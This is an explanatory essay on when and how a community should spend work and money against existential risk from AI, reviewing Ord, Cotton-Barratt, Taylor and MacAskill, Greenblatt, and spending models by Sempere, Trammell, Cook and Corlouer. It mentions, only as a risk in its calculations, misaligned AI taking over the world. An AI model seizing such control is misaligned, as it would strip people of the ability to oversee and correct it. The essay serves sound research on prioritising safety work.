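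On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the Global Priorities Project version of Ord's essay pointed out that someone who starts early in a growing field does a larger share of the work. Another replied that whoever takes the easy results leaves harder ones for everybody else, so the two effects should cancel out. The reply is right for a single problem with a fixed deadline. As an exception, the second reader noted that early work has a larger effect if the field's later growth depends on how much work people have already done.

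Because of nearsightedness, an early year of work may still add less than a full year to the total, so Cotton-Barratt multiplies each year by its relevance factor before adding it up. If everyone in the growing group did direct work for thirty years, this weighted total would be roughly 10,000 years. A year of work at the start would add 0.1 to it and a year at the end would add 1, so the late year would still be worth ten times as much, even with depletion.

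### A larger share of a small field

Depletion can offset nearsightedness when early work adds to a smaller total. A year with a relevance factor of 0.1 in a field that will only ever do 1,000 weighted years of work is worth 0.1/1,000, or 1/10,000. A perfectly aimed year in a field that will do 10,000 weighted years is worth the same. So a worker may do as much good with poorly aimed work on a neglected problem as with well-aimed work on one that thousands of people will take up later.

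The smaller field could be working on a different danger, or on the same danger if it arrives sooner than expected. If the danger arrives in five years, the group of 100 will have completed about 610 working years, compared with 16,400 if it arrives in thirty. Ignoring differences in how well the work is aimed, an extra year of work counts for 27 times as much in the early case. This matters when the date is unknown.

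The width of the range of possible difficulties matters much less than the size of the field. If one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across six powers of ten and another's across three, an extra year on the first is worth half as much, other things being equal. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a later forum post, uses the same model to limit how much problems are likely to differ in how easy it is to make progress on them. It argues that calling one cause 100 times easier than another is a strong claim, because it requires that the easier cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the harder one.

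Real dangers usually involve many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic for a whole field too, if its problems vary greatly in difficulty and the harder ones are not systematically more valuable. For example, a field might have ten problems that each need one year of work, ten that each need ten years and ten that each need 100. Solving the three sets from easiest to hardest takes 10, 100 and 1,000 years of work, but each set brings roughly the same benefit.

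The result does not depend much on the order in which people choose problems. Cotton-Barratt gives an example with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. People divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems. After 1,000 units of work, the return on a further unit is about a quarter of what it was after 200. With logarithmic returns, it would be a fifth.

Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns to the total resources spent so far would produce this pattern, but so could severe crowding, if the extra researchers in each year added almost nothing. We can't tell from Rescher's observation which effect was responsible.

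Cotton-Barratt also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors rather than discoveries, which may be a poor measure of progress. But if he is right, this matters because many fields that study existential risks are young. With square-root returns, a year of work in a field that will receive 1,000 years of work in total is worth only about 3.2 times as much as a year in one that will receive 10,000. This would offset only about a third of a tenfold loss from nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt warns that his models' conclusions could change substantially if returns diminish at a different rate.

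### When small efforts achieve nothing

Returns do not always diminish from the start. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that combines a problem of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. An effort of 500 units cannot succeed, however easy the unknown part is. For instance, nobody could develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people for $2 million, so doubling a budget of $1 million would not by itself noticeably improve the chance of success.

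Early work on such a task can still be useful if later workers complete it. If people do 100 of the 1,000 routine units now, their successors have only 900 left. The early effort is wasted only if nobody finishes the task, or if the project closes and its records are lost before anyone does.

Having only a few people work early on is much more wasteful when a project needs several people working at the same time to achieve anything. A laboratory may need four people just to keep its equipment running, so that only the fifth and later members produce research. Two people working there for ten years would then produce nothing, while ten people working there for two years would produce 12 person-years of research from the same 20 person-years of work.

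The equal-value rule can give the worst possible answer in this situation. If a period's results rise with the square of the number of workers, splitting ten people equally between two periods produces 5² + 5² = 50 units. The last worker is worth the same in both periods, so this split satisfies the rule. But putting all ten in one period produces 100. A group should therefore concentrate its workers until the average result per person stops rising, and apply the equal-value rule only beyond that point. (Some spending models build in this pattern with an S-shaped curve for the chance of success.)

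A minimum team size also affects how much early research a group should do to find out which danger is real. In the earlier example of ten people and two possible dangers, one researcher on each was enough, and the expected good was 74 units. If it takes three people to learn anything about a danger, the group has to put six of its ten members on early research, and the expected good falls to 62. If it takes five, all ten must start at once, and the expected good falls to 50, the same as if the group had guessed which danger was real.

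## When the date of the danger is unknown

So far, the group of 100 has known when the danger would arrive. A real group has to choose between scenarios with different dates. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives in five years and a 90% chance that it arrives in thirty. The late scenario is nine times as likely, but with logarithmic returns an extra year of work counts for 27 times as much in the near one, because the group will have done much less work by then. Allowing for the odds, an hour of direct work aimed at the near scenario is worth about three times as much as an hour aimed at the late one.

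Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that present work should favour early scenarios more than their probability alone would justify, because only people working now can prepare for a danger that comes soon, while many others will be able to prepare for one that comes late. He added that work whose benefits are far off may achieve nothing, because another catastrophe may strike first or unforeseen events may ruin the preparations.

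The reader of Ord's essay who drew attention to early workers' share of a growing field had made a similar point in July 2014 by comparing two possible dates for the danger. If AI might become dangerous in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research would happen after the first 20, then people working in 2014 would do a larger share of the total if the danger came in 10. The objection that early workers only take easy results that later workers would have found applies within a single scenario, but the reader was comparing two scenarios with different amounts of total research.

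Ord's essay gives nearsightedness as the reason to put off direct work. When the date of the danger is uncertain, nearsightedness is also a reason to do some direct work now on dangers that could come soon. If the relevance factor again rises from 0.1 to 1 over thirty years, work done five years before a danger has a factor of 0.68, nearly seven times that of work done thirty years before. When relevance is applied to both the extra hour and the totals it adds to, the advantage of work on near dangers rises from about three times to about 14 times.

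But this compares direct work only with other direct work. On the same figures, an hour of recruiting for the late scenario is better than an hour of direct work on the near one if the recruiting brings in more than about three hours of later work. Ord's guess of a hundred is far above that. Cotton-Barratt said only that the case for early scenarios might outweigh the higher returns from preparatory work.

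### Cotton-Barratt's two models

To see how large these effects might be, Cotton-Barratt compared two versions of the AI safety problem. In the "soon" version (S), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" version (L), it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. His first model gives the direct value of a little extra work on S relative to L:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

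Here p is the chance of facing each version, and n is the relevance of work done now. r is the total work, weighted by relevance, that each version will receive by the time people need the solution. The last ratio has L on top because an extra year adds less to a larger total.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Eight answered the question about probability after a discussion, and five answered each of the other questions without discussion.

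| Ratio | Lowest answer | Median | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the time of need, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done by 2015, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrived within the 70 years, it had about an 18% chance of arriving in the first 20. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon version was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later version.

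Cotton-Barratt noted that the third ratio should use the expected value of 1/r, because the value of an extra year of work is proportional to 1/r. Suppose the soon version will receive 1,000 years of work, and the later version will receive either 1,000 or 100,000, with equal probability. The average of 1/1,000 and 1/100,000 is about 1/1,980, so an extra year on the later version is worth about half as much as one on the soon version. Using the later version's average total of 50,500 years would give about a fiftieth. A researcher who was very unsure about the later total and answered with its average would therefore have overstated the case for the soon version.

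The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do. The second goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that all later growth comes from work already done. Suppose people have done 50 years of work on the soon version and 150 on the later one. One more year raises the first total by 2% and the second by 0.67%, and each total then stays higher by that percentage for as long as it grows. With logarithmic returns, a 2% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total has reached 500 years or 50,000. The date of the danger therefore drops out, leaving only the probabilities and the work already done, h:

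v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so on this model work on the later version was worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the assumptions favoured later work too much. As with recruiting, outside events may cause much of a field's growth, and the growth may level off before the danger arrives.

He expected the truth to lie between the two models. With the other medians unchanged, the first model favours the soon version if its probability is above about 6%, and the second does so only if it is above 25%. The researchers' median of 18% falls between these thresholds, so the models give different answers.

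The results are also sensitive to the estimates used. Multiplying the lowest answers to the first model's three questions gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The second model's results range from 0.17 to 17. These extremes combine answers from different people, so they may exaggerate how far any two researchers disagreed. Even so, Cotton-Barratt found that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The estimates came from a few colleagues in 2015, when he wrote that almost everyone considered AI much more likely to come later than soon. Forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates.

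Cotton-Barratt thought the two kinds of work were similar enough in value that an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He concluded that people working on the later version should choose projects largely for their ability to attract more work. He also thought, more tentatively, that the soon version deserved more attention than it was getting.

Part of his reason was psychological. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably look foolish, because when the event doesn't happen, people will think it was never likely. He recognised that people also like problems to be close and concrete, which would draw them to the soon version, but he guessed that the fear of looking foolish was stronger. He also worried that people might take a large effort on the soon version as a promise that AI was coming soon,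 which would make it harder to win attention for the later version when nothing happened.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord returned to the problem in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. People who work on AI use "timelines" to mean how long it will be before AI transforms the world, and they often divide into camps with short and long timelines. Ord thinks most of them should belong to neither camp and should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest.

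One of Ord's examples is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with short timelines. For AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates well beyond 2050. Ord divided this forecast by American presidential terms, which put 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later ones. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would ignore 65% of the probability.

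Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to have their effect before AI reaches it. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval is three to 100 years away.

These dates determine how much value a project loses because it may finish too late. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to find it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. The book is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that has its effect immediately. A project that takes until 2038 would have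 to do twice as much good.

This calculation overstates the value of slow projects if work has more leverage in near scenarios. Leverage is the expected effect of a unit of work if a particular scenario occurs. If work has three times as much leverage when transformative AI arrives within five years, a project that misses those scenarios retains only 57% of its value, rather than 80%. At ten times the leverage, it retains 29%. Ord acknowledges that direct work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

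Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive. This is because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord nearly decided not to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AI might come too soon. He now considers writing it one of the best things he has done.

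Long timelines also change which direct work is useful. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead AI research, and China may have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Mass unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to rely less on the details of today's world, to be more open to policies that seem impossible now, and to avoid compromising their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments. These consequences of nearsightedness affect which project to choose rather than whether to work now or later.

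### Leverage in near and late scenarios

People who favour short timelines often argue that near scenarios have more leverage because they are neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Two months before Ord's essay, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill questioned this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

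Taylor and MacAskill accept both arguments for near scenarios but think they leave out a lot. In a later scenario, people concerned about AI have longer to build up money, staff and knowledge. AI may also improve more slowly once it has automated its own research, which would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI's help. On the other hand, governments and others will probably do more about the danger by then, so any one group may have less left to achieve.

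They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows. If people keep control of AI but a handful of them then seize power over everyone else, much of the benefit disappears. The value of work against AI takeover is therefore the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without takeover. To estimate that expected value, they each gave the chance of overcoming each of four further obstacles, assuming the earlier ones had been overcome.

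| Chance of | 2027 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 14% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
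| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on 2035. In their view, an early date makes it more likely that a small group will seize power, while a late date makes it more likely that China will lead, which they think also increases the risk of concentrated power. Taylor's figures imply that someone should aim at 2027 rather than 2035 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more there. MacAskill's figures require 54% more. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, so she should prefer 2035 to 2045 by about 75% rather than the 93% in the note.)

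Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably should not, because there is little time before 2027 to train people or start organisations that could use tens of billions of dollars. This is another example of crowding, since money arrives faster than a small field can use it. By 2035, a funder might also be able to pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that people can control.

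Some work, such as making coups harder, aims to improve the future rather than prevent an AI takeover. This work has its full effect only if people avoid a takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if AI comes later. They tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus on later arrival dates, such as 2045, although they are unsure whether the work becomes easier or harder with time.

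MacAskill and Taylor don't place much weight on their numbers. MacAskill's estimate of the value of a future without takeover is about a fifth to a third of Taylor's at each date. They initially expected this value to be highest on long timelines, and say they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their more durable contribution is adding a term for this value, which Cotton-Barratt's models lack. Applying their comparison of 2027 with 2035 to Cotton-Barratt's first model would reduce the advantage of the soon version from 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6, a small change compared with a range of 0.12 to 153.

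In a reply to Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people should spread their probability over many dates. But he thought most people, or at least most of the talent, should still focus on short timelines. He thought early scenarios were neglected and easier to plan for, because the world would have changed little, and he expected people to think better about problems that feel close. He also considered early scenarios riskier and thought most work had more leverage where the risk was greater.

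That last claim holds only up to a point. Suppose the same amount of work always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the chance of success is p, a small amount of work then changes it in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The work would therefore reduce a 50% risk by 2.8 times as many percentage points as a 10% risk, but it would reduce a 90% risk by the same amount as a 10% risk. Another reader of Ord's essay similarly concluded that if researchers are unlikely to solve alignment before an early deadline, short timelines favour efforts to delay AI over alignment research.

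Greenblatt also expected AI sooner than Ord did. He gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Some of the difference comes from the choice of milestone, since automated AI research might come well before AI that fits Ord's definition. But someone who treated Greenblatt's milestone as the deadline would expect a five-year project to lose half its value instead of a fifth.

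Greenblatt's final reason was that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, and does little harm, while long projects help less if AI comes early. Suppose a quick project does 3 units of good if the deadline comes within five years and 0.5 if it comes later, while a five-year project does nothing if the deadline comes within five years. With Greenblatt's 50% chance of an early deadline, the quick project does 1.75 units of good on average, so the long one must do more than 3.5 units when it finishes in time to be the better choice. With Ord's 20%, the quick project averages 1 unit, and the long one needs to do more than 1.25. The disagreement about dates therefore changes the choice only if the long project would do between 1.25 and 3.5 units of good, and above that range the long project is better on either view.

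People also disagree about how much harm quick work can do in a late scenario. One reader objected that AI companies use the possibility of early AI to justify pushing ahead, which brings the danger closer. Taylor and MacAskill think quick research can build a community that later moves on to other problems, as Greenblatt would expect. But they add that some work for late scenarios, such as developing AI safety research in China, has to begin early.

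Greenblatt took one argument for focusing on longer timelines more seriously than the others. On this argument, more people should plan for AI to come late if a large share of work should go to improving the future rather than preventing AI takeover, and if such work has more leverage in that case. This is close to Taylor and MacAskill's view. Greenblatt doubted both parts of the argument but was very unsure.

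### Dividing the dates between people

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord objected to suggestions that everybody should do only work that could make a difference within a year. He thought someone in another profession might be right to move into AI policy even if she needed a year of study first. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, hadn't heard anyone give advice that extreme. Wiblin thought people might be exaggerating out of frustration at how little urgency they saw, and Ord agreed that some of them might only want a small shift towards faster projects.

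Ord himself told Wiblin that perhaps half the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should be replaced by quicker ones once people account for when AI might arrive. In his summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Wiblin puts the likely loss on a five-year project at 20% or even 50%. But a project that multiplies its effect by ten would still be worth eight times as much after a 20% loss, and five times as much after a 50% loss.

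He compares the choice to planning for a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. A town can't build earthworks in time for an eruption next year, so it needs an evacuation plan. But if it prepares only the plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. The town needs both, but different people can work on each.

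Ord recommends the same specialisation for AI. Governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals concentrate on the one they are best placed to prepare for, since one person's work hardly changes the total work done on any scenario. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it just because AI might come first, and someone who is useful now should carry on. Ord also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, since a plan can be right even if it probably won't succeed.

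A portfolio need not divide people evenly, however. In the example at the start, the group gave the near scenario a 10% chance. If returns are logarithmic and work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other, the group should divide its total work over the thirty years in proportion to the probabilities. The near scenario should then get 10% of 16,400 working years, or 1,640. The group will do only 610 in the first five years, so it should aim all its direct work in that period at the near scenario. It should split this early work only if it puts the near scenario's chance below 3.7%.

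This result depends on thousands of working years becoming available later without anyone preparing for them now. If they will become available only because some members recruit, train and start institutions today, those members are already preparing for the late scenario, even when all the direct work goes to the near one. Another reason to hold some people back is that there may not be enough useful work on the near scenario for everyone at once.

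How a community should shift its work therefore depends on how it already divides that work. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt expected too few people to prepare for early AI. Ord thinks people already working on the AI transition now hedge strongly towards early dates and may even be betting on them, though he admits that the whole portfolio is hard to see. His main evidence is that he hears many more appeals for work on short timelines than on long ones. The reader who favoured delaying AI disagreed, saying that many researchers working on problems other than alignment never consider how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Both could be right, since people in a field can talk constantly about early dates while many of them do work that will be useful only if AI comes late.

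Counts of people in AI safety, such as the estimate of 1,100 for 2025, don't show which dates those people are preparing for. A survey of when each project would have its effect, and how much of its value would remain if AI arrived in three years, would help settle the question. Ord is more confident in his assessment of governments. He thinks they give far too little attention to the possibility of early AI, and that this is a bigger mistake than any overconfidence among his colleagues.

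## Models that compute a schedule

Growth, crowding, nearsightedness and an uncertain date affect a group together, and each changes the best response to the others. For example, if a group recruits heavily now, it will have many more people doing direct work later. Each will add less because they will crowd each other, which weakens the case for recruiting them. Calculations that treat one effect at a time leave out these interactions.

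In a schedule model, the modeller lists the stocks a group can build up, such as money or members, and writes an equation for how the group's choices change each one. The modeller also chooses a goal, such as the highest chance of surviving the danger, and uses optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics, to find the sequence of choices over time that best achieves it. This sequence follows a wider version of the equal-value rule. Whenever the group divides its money between several uses, including saving it for later, the last dollar is worth the same in each.

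### A movement with money and members

The model closest to the question of labour began in 2020 as a summer project at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, an unfinished draft, sets out equations for a movement that has two stocks, capital K and members L:

dK/dt = rK − k₁ − k₂ + wE

dL/dt = −dL + f(k₂, L₂)

Capital earns a return r. The movement spends k₁ a year on direct work and k₂ on recruiting. Of its members, E take ordinary jobs and donate their pay of w each, L₂ work as recruiters, and the rest do direct work. Members leave at a rate d. The number of new recruits rises with k₂ and L₂, with diminishing returns. The movement can also hire outsiders at the wage its own members could earn.

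The goal is to maximize the total value of direct work over all future years. Each year's work has diminishing returns, and later years count for less at a discount rate δ, which includes the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe or of the movement losing its money or its values.

The results give a rough order for the three activities rather than dates at which each one peaks. A movement that starts poor and can't borrow puts nearly all its money into recruiting at first, because recruiting brings a higher return than investment. Earning can also be worthwhile early, while money is short. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) explains that the share of members who earn falls towards zero as capital accumulates, though someone with an unusually high salary might keep earning. The number of members eventually levels off, and so do the shares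 doing direct work and recruiting. Spending on these two activities grows at different rates, so nearly all the money ends up going to one of them.

Membership levels off because people leave in proportion to the movement's size while recruiting gets steadily harder. Sempere acknowledges that the movement could keep growing if returns diminished less sharply.

If the movement can hire outsiders to do the same work, one more member is worth only the pay she saves it. In the draft's main example, investments return 6% a year, 5% of members leave each year and wages grow by 3% a year. Her value is then 1/(0.06 + 0.05 − 0.03), or 12.5 years' pay. The movement should stop recruiting when the next member would cost more than that, unless outsiders can't do the work, which may often be true of research on an unfamiliar danger.

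The long-run results tell us little about a danger thirty years away. In the same example, the number of people doing direct work, including those the movement hires, rises by only 0.04% a year relative to membership. At that rate, the ratio takes nearly 2,000 years to double. The results for membership and spending also hold only for a "patient" movement, one for which

δ < r − γη

where γ is the growth of labour productivity and η measures how quickly returns diminish (1 means logarithmic returns). If we use the draft's 3% wage growth for γ and its value of 1.1 for η, the right-hand side is 2.7%. A danger with a one in thirty chance of arriving each year and ending the movement's work would by itself put δ at 3.3%, so the movement would not count as patient. Michael Dickens, commenting on the model, pointed out that money can leave a movement as well, when donors lose interest. Trammell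 replied that this lowers the effective return r, which makes patience less likely still.

Sempere and Trammell also leave out two things that matter a great deal for existential risk. The movement in their model cannot reduce δ by making a catastrophe less likely. It also cannot do research that makes its later work more effective, so the model has no course setting.

The draft suggests that a group need not find the exact best path. Under a rule of thumb that divides members equally between direct work and recruiting, and spends 1% of capital a year, direct work grows by 2.7% a year in the long run, compared with 3.0% on the best path. If both started at the same level, the best path would be producing about 10% more direct work after thirty years.

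### Research, influence and money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a danger with an uncertain date. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Spending adds to two stocks. Research (R) includes technical knowledge and also trained researchers, and influence (I) includes personal connections and laws. With their best guesses filled in, the equations for money (M) and the two stocks are

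dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x and y are the yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. The return r starts at 20%, because donations to the movement had been growing quickly, and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent crowding, so doubling the spending in a year adds 23% to new research and 15% to new influence. The term I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for those who already have some. The factor c represents competition from others who want to influence the same companies. It was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and eventually falls to 0.02.

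The last term in each of the lower two equations is the loss of old work. Influence loses half its value every 2.8 years, so about 8% of what the funder buys today will be left in ten years. Research loses 3% a year and keeps about 74% of its value over the same period.

This loss represents nearsightedness, and at 3% a year it is mild. Research done thirty years early would keep 41% of its value. The loss would have to be 7.7% a year to match Ord's guess that such research would keep a tenth. Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Over the 28 years from 2022, that implies an annual loss of 4% to 16%, so the 3% he used favours early research more than even his most optimistic guess.

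The two stocks combine into preparedness, S:

S = [aR^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ determines how well one can replace the other. They are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1. At very low values, the scarcer one limits preparedness no matter how much the funder has of the other. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought the problem was mainly technical but impossible to solve without influencing AI developers.

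If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and k sets how steeply the chance rises around it. The funder then maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

This formula multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results over all dates. The 2% discount allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. The user enters the probability that AGI arrives by each of two dates, such as 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the program fits a smooth curve through them to get p(t).

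### The best rate of spending

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the main funders were spending at most 3% of their AI safety capital each year. In their model, the best average rate for 2022 to 2030 was between 5% and 35%, with the spending split about equally between research and influence. The table gives approximate rates and, in brackets, the gain in U over spending a fixed 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
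|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The rates are rough, and Cook and Corlouer elsewhere give 6.5% for the hard case with a 2050 median. In their summary, they estimate the gain over the community's actual spending at 15% to 50%, which doesn't match the lower figures here.

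The best schedule is usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the return on the capital and keeping the capital constant. These gains are proportional, so with the standard inputs, where U is 0.317, a 15% gain is about four percentage points.

Slower growth of the funder's money lowers the best spending rate, but even at 5% growth it stays above what the community was spending. A higher discount rate raises the best rate. Weaker crowding also raises it, probably because the funder then wastes less by buying research quickly, and lasting research is useful as soon as she has it.

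The result for serial research is harder to interpret. Cook and Corlouer multiply new research by R^α, where R is the research accumulated so far. Further research therefore gets cheaper as R grows if α is positive, and more expensive if α is negative. They treat an α of −0.5 as highly serial research and 0.5 as highly parallel, and find that the funder should spend faster in both cases than when α is zero. They had no explanation for the serial result. But a negative α describes research that gets harder as the easier results are used up, rather than research whose steps must be done in order, because in this equation more money always brings results sooner. The test therefore doesn't show how a long chain of steps would change the schedule.

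To see how much the results depend on the inputs, Cook later drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges and looked for rules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage rule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples, but for someone unsure of the inputs, the results suggest a much lower rate than the 35% in the table. The bottom of the range, 4%, is also the baseline rate.

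### Saving for the steep part of the curve

The hard row of the table has both the highest and lowest rates, and the S-shaped curve helps explain why. The curve is nearly flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle, and flat again near certainty. A funder at the low end gains little from a small improvement, so if the danger is far enough away, she may do better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part.

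Suppose each unit of preparedness doubles the odds of success, and the danger is equally likely to come early or late. A funder can buy two units now, which will help whenever the danger comes, or save her money and buy six units later, which will help only if it comes late. The better choice depends on the odds of success before she buys any units.

| Chance of success with no spending | Average chance if she spends now | Average chance if she saves |
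|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 74% |

If she starts at 1%, she should save unless she is more than 92% sure the danger will come early. If she starts at 50%, she should spend now, because she is already on the steep part and saving would leave her no better prepared for an early danger.

Cook and Corlouer found the same pattern when they changed the funder's starting money. With ten times as much, she spends a much larger share immediately, and with a tenth as much she saves. Raising her money from a thousandth of the standard amount to a hundredth adds 0.013 to U. The next tenfold increase adds 0.048, and the one after that adds 0.225. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would add the same amount. If success follows an S-shaped curve, the earlier rule that an extra year of work is worth 1/x may therefore overestimate what a very small effort achieves.

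If AGI will probably come soon, saving in case it comes late is rarely best in the model, partly because of crowding. Money that grows by 8.5% a year increases fivefold in twenty years, but spending five times as much in one year buys only about 60% more research. Saving was best in the example where the initial chance of success was 0.1%, the discount rate was only 0.5%, and research could largely replace influence. Conversely, a funder who expects AGI in 2050 may still need to spend quickly if research cannot replace influence and influence is about to become much more expensive.

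### A late warning

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend some of her remaining money before then. U was 36% higher than with no warning if she could spend 10% of what remained over six months, and 56% higher if she could spend 20% over a year.

A warning increased the best rate of earlier spending, though one might expect it to encourage saving. Their assumptions suggest two reasons. First, they thought money would buy little research in those last months, so they gave late research spending an exponent of 0.05. A funder with only a tenth as much money left could then still buy 89% as much research, so she gains a great deal from keeping some money but little from keeping more. Second, they assumed that doubling the research done beforehand would make last-minute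 research 23% more productive, which also favors spending early.

These figures are unreliable, however. Cook later acknowledged that Trammell had found a problem in this part of the model, and that he had not recomputed the results. The problem is that the modeled value of late spending relative to ordinary spending depends on the unit of money. At $800 million a year, measured in millions, ordinary spending produces 7.4 units of research and late spending produces 1.4. When the same sum is measured in billions, ordinary spending produces 0.94 and late spending 0.99, which makes late spending look slightly better. The results in the main table assume no late spending, so this error does not affect them.

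### From money to labour

Workers cannot save their hours, so a rate such as 12% of capital a year has no direct equivalent for them. Much of what Ord would call preparatory work counts as spending in the model, because training a researcher adds to the stock of research and meeting a minister adds to influence. A funder could therefore follow advice both to spend faster and to do more preparation first, for example by paying for doctorates.

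Cook and Corlouer's alternative model is closer to Ord's distinction. It has a single stock of capacity, including people, skills and trust, that grows over time. The group can use up this capacity to do direct work, which soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the group should at first use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year. If the median is 2030, it should use 5% to 10%. The heaviest use comes after the most likely date of arrival. If capacity grows by 20% a year while the chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls by 5% a year, a unit kept for another year becomes 1.2 units, each 0.95 times as likely to be needed, so the group gains 14% by waiting.

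This result matches Ord's view that direct work should come late, but the model's inputs nearly guarantee it. The model assumes that direct work loses half its value every 17 months and that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. It also assumes that direct work uses up every kind of capacity. That is reasonable for favours from a politician, but a researcher who spends a year on direct work keeps her skills and may improve them.

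### Inputs from 2022

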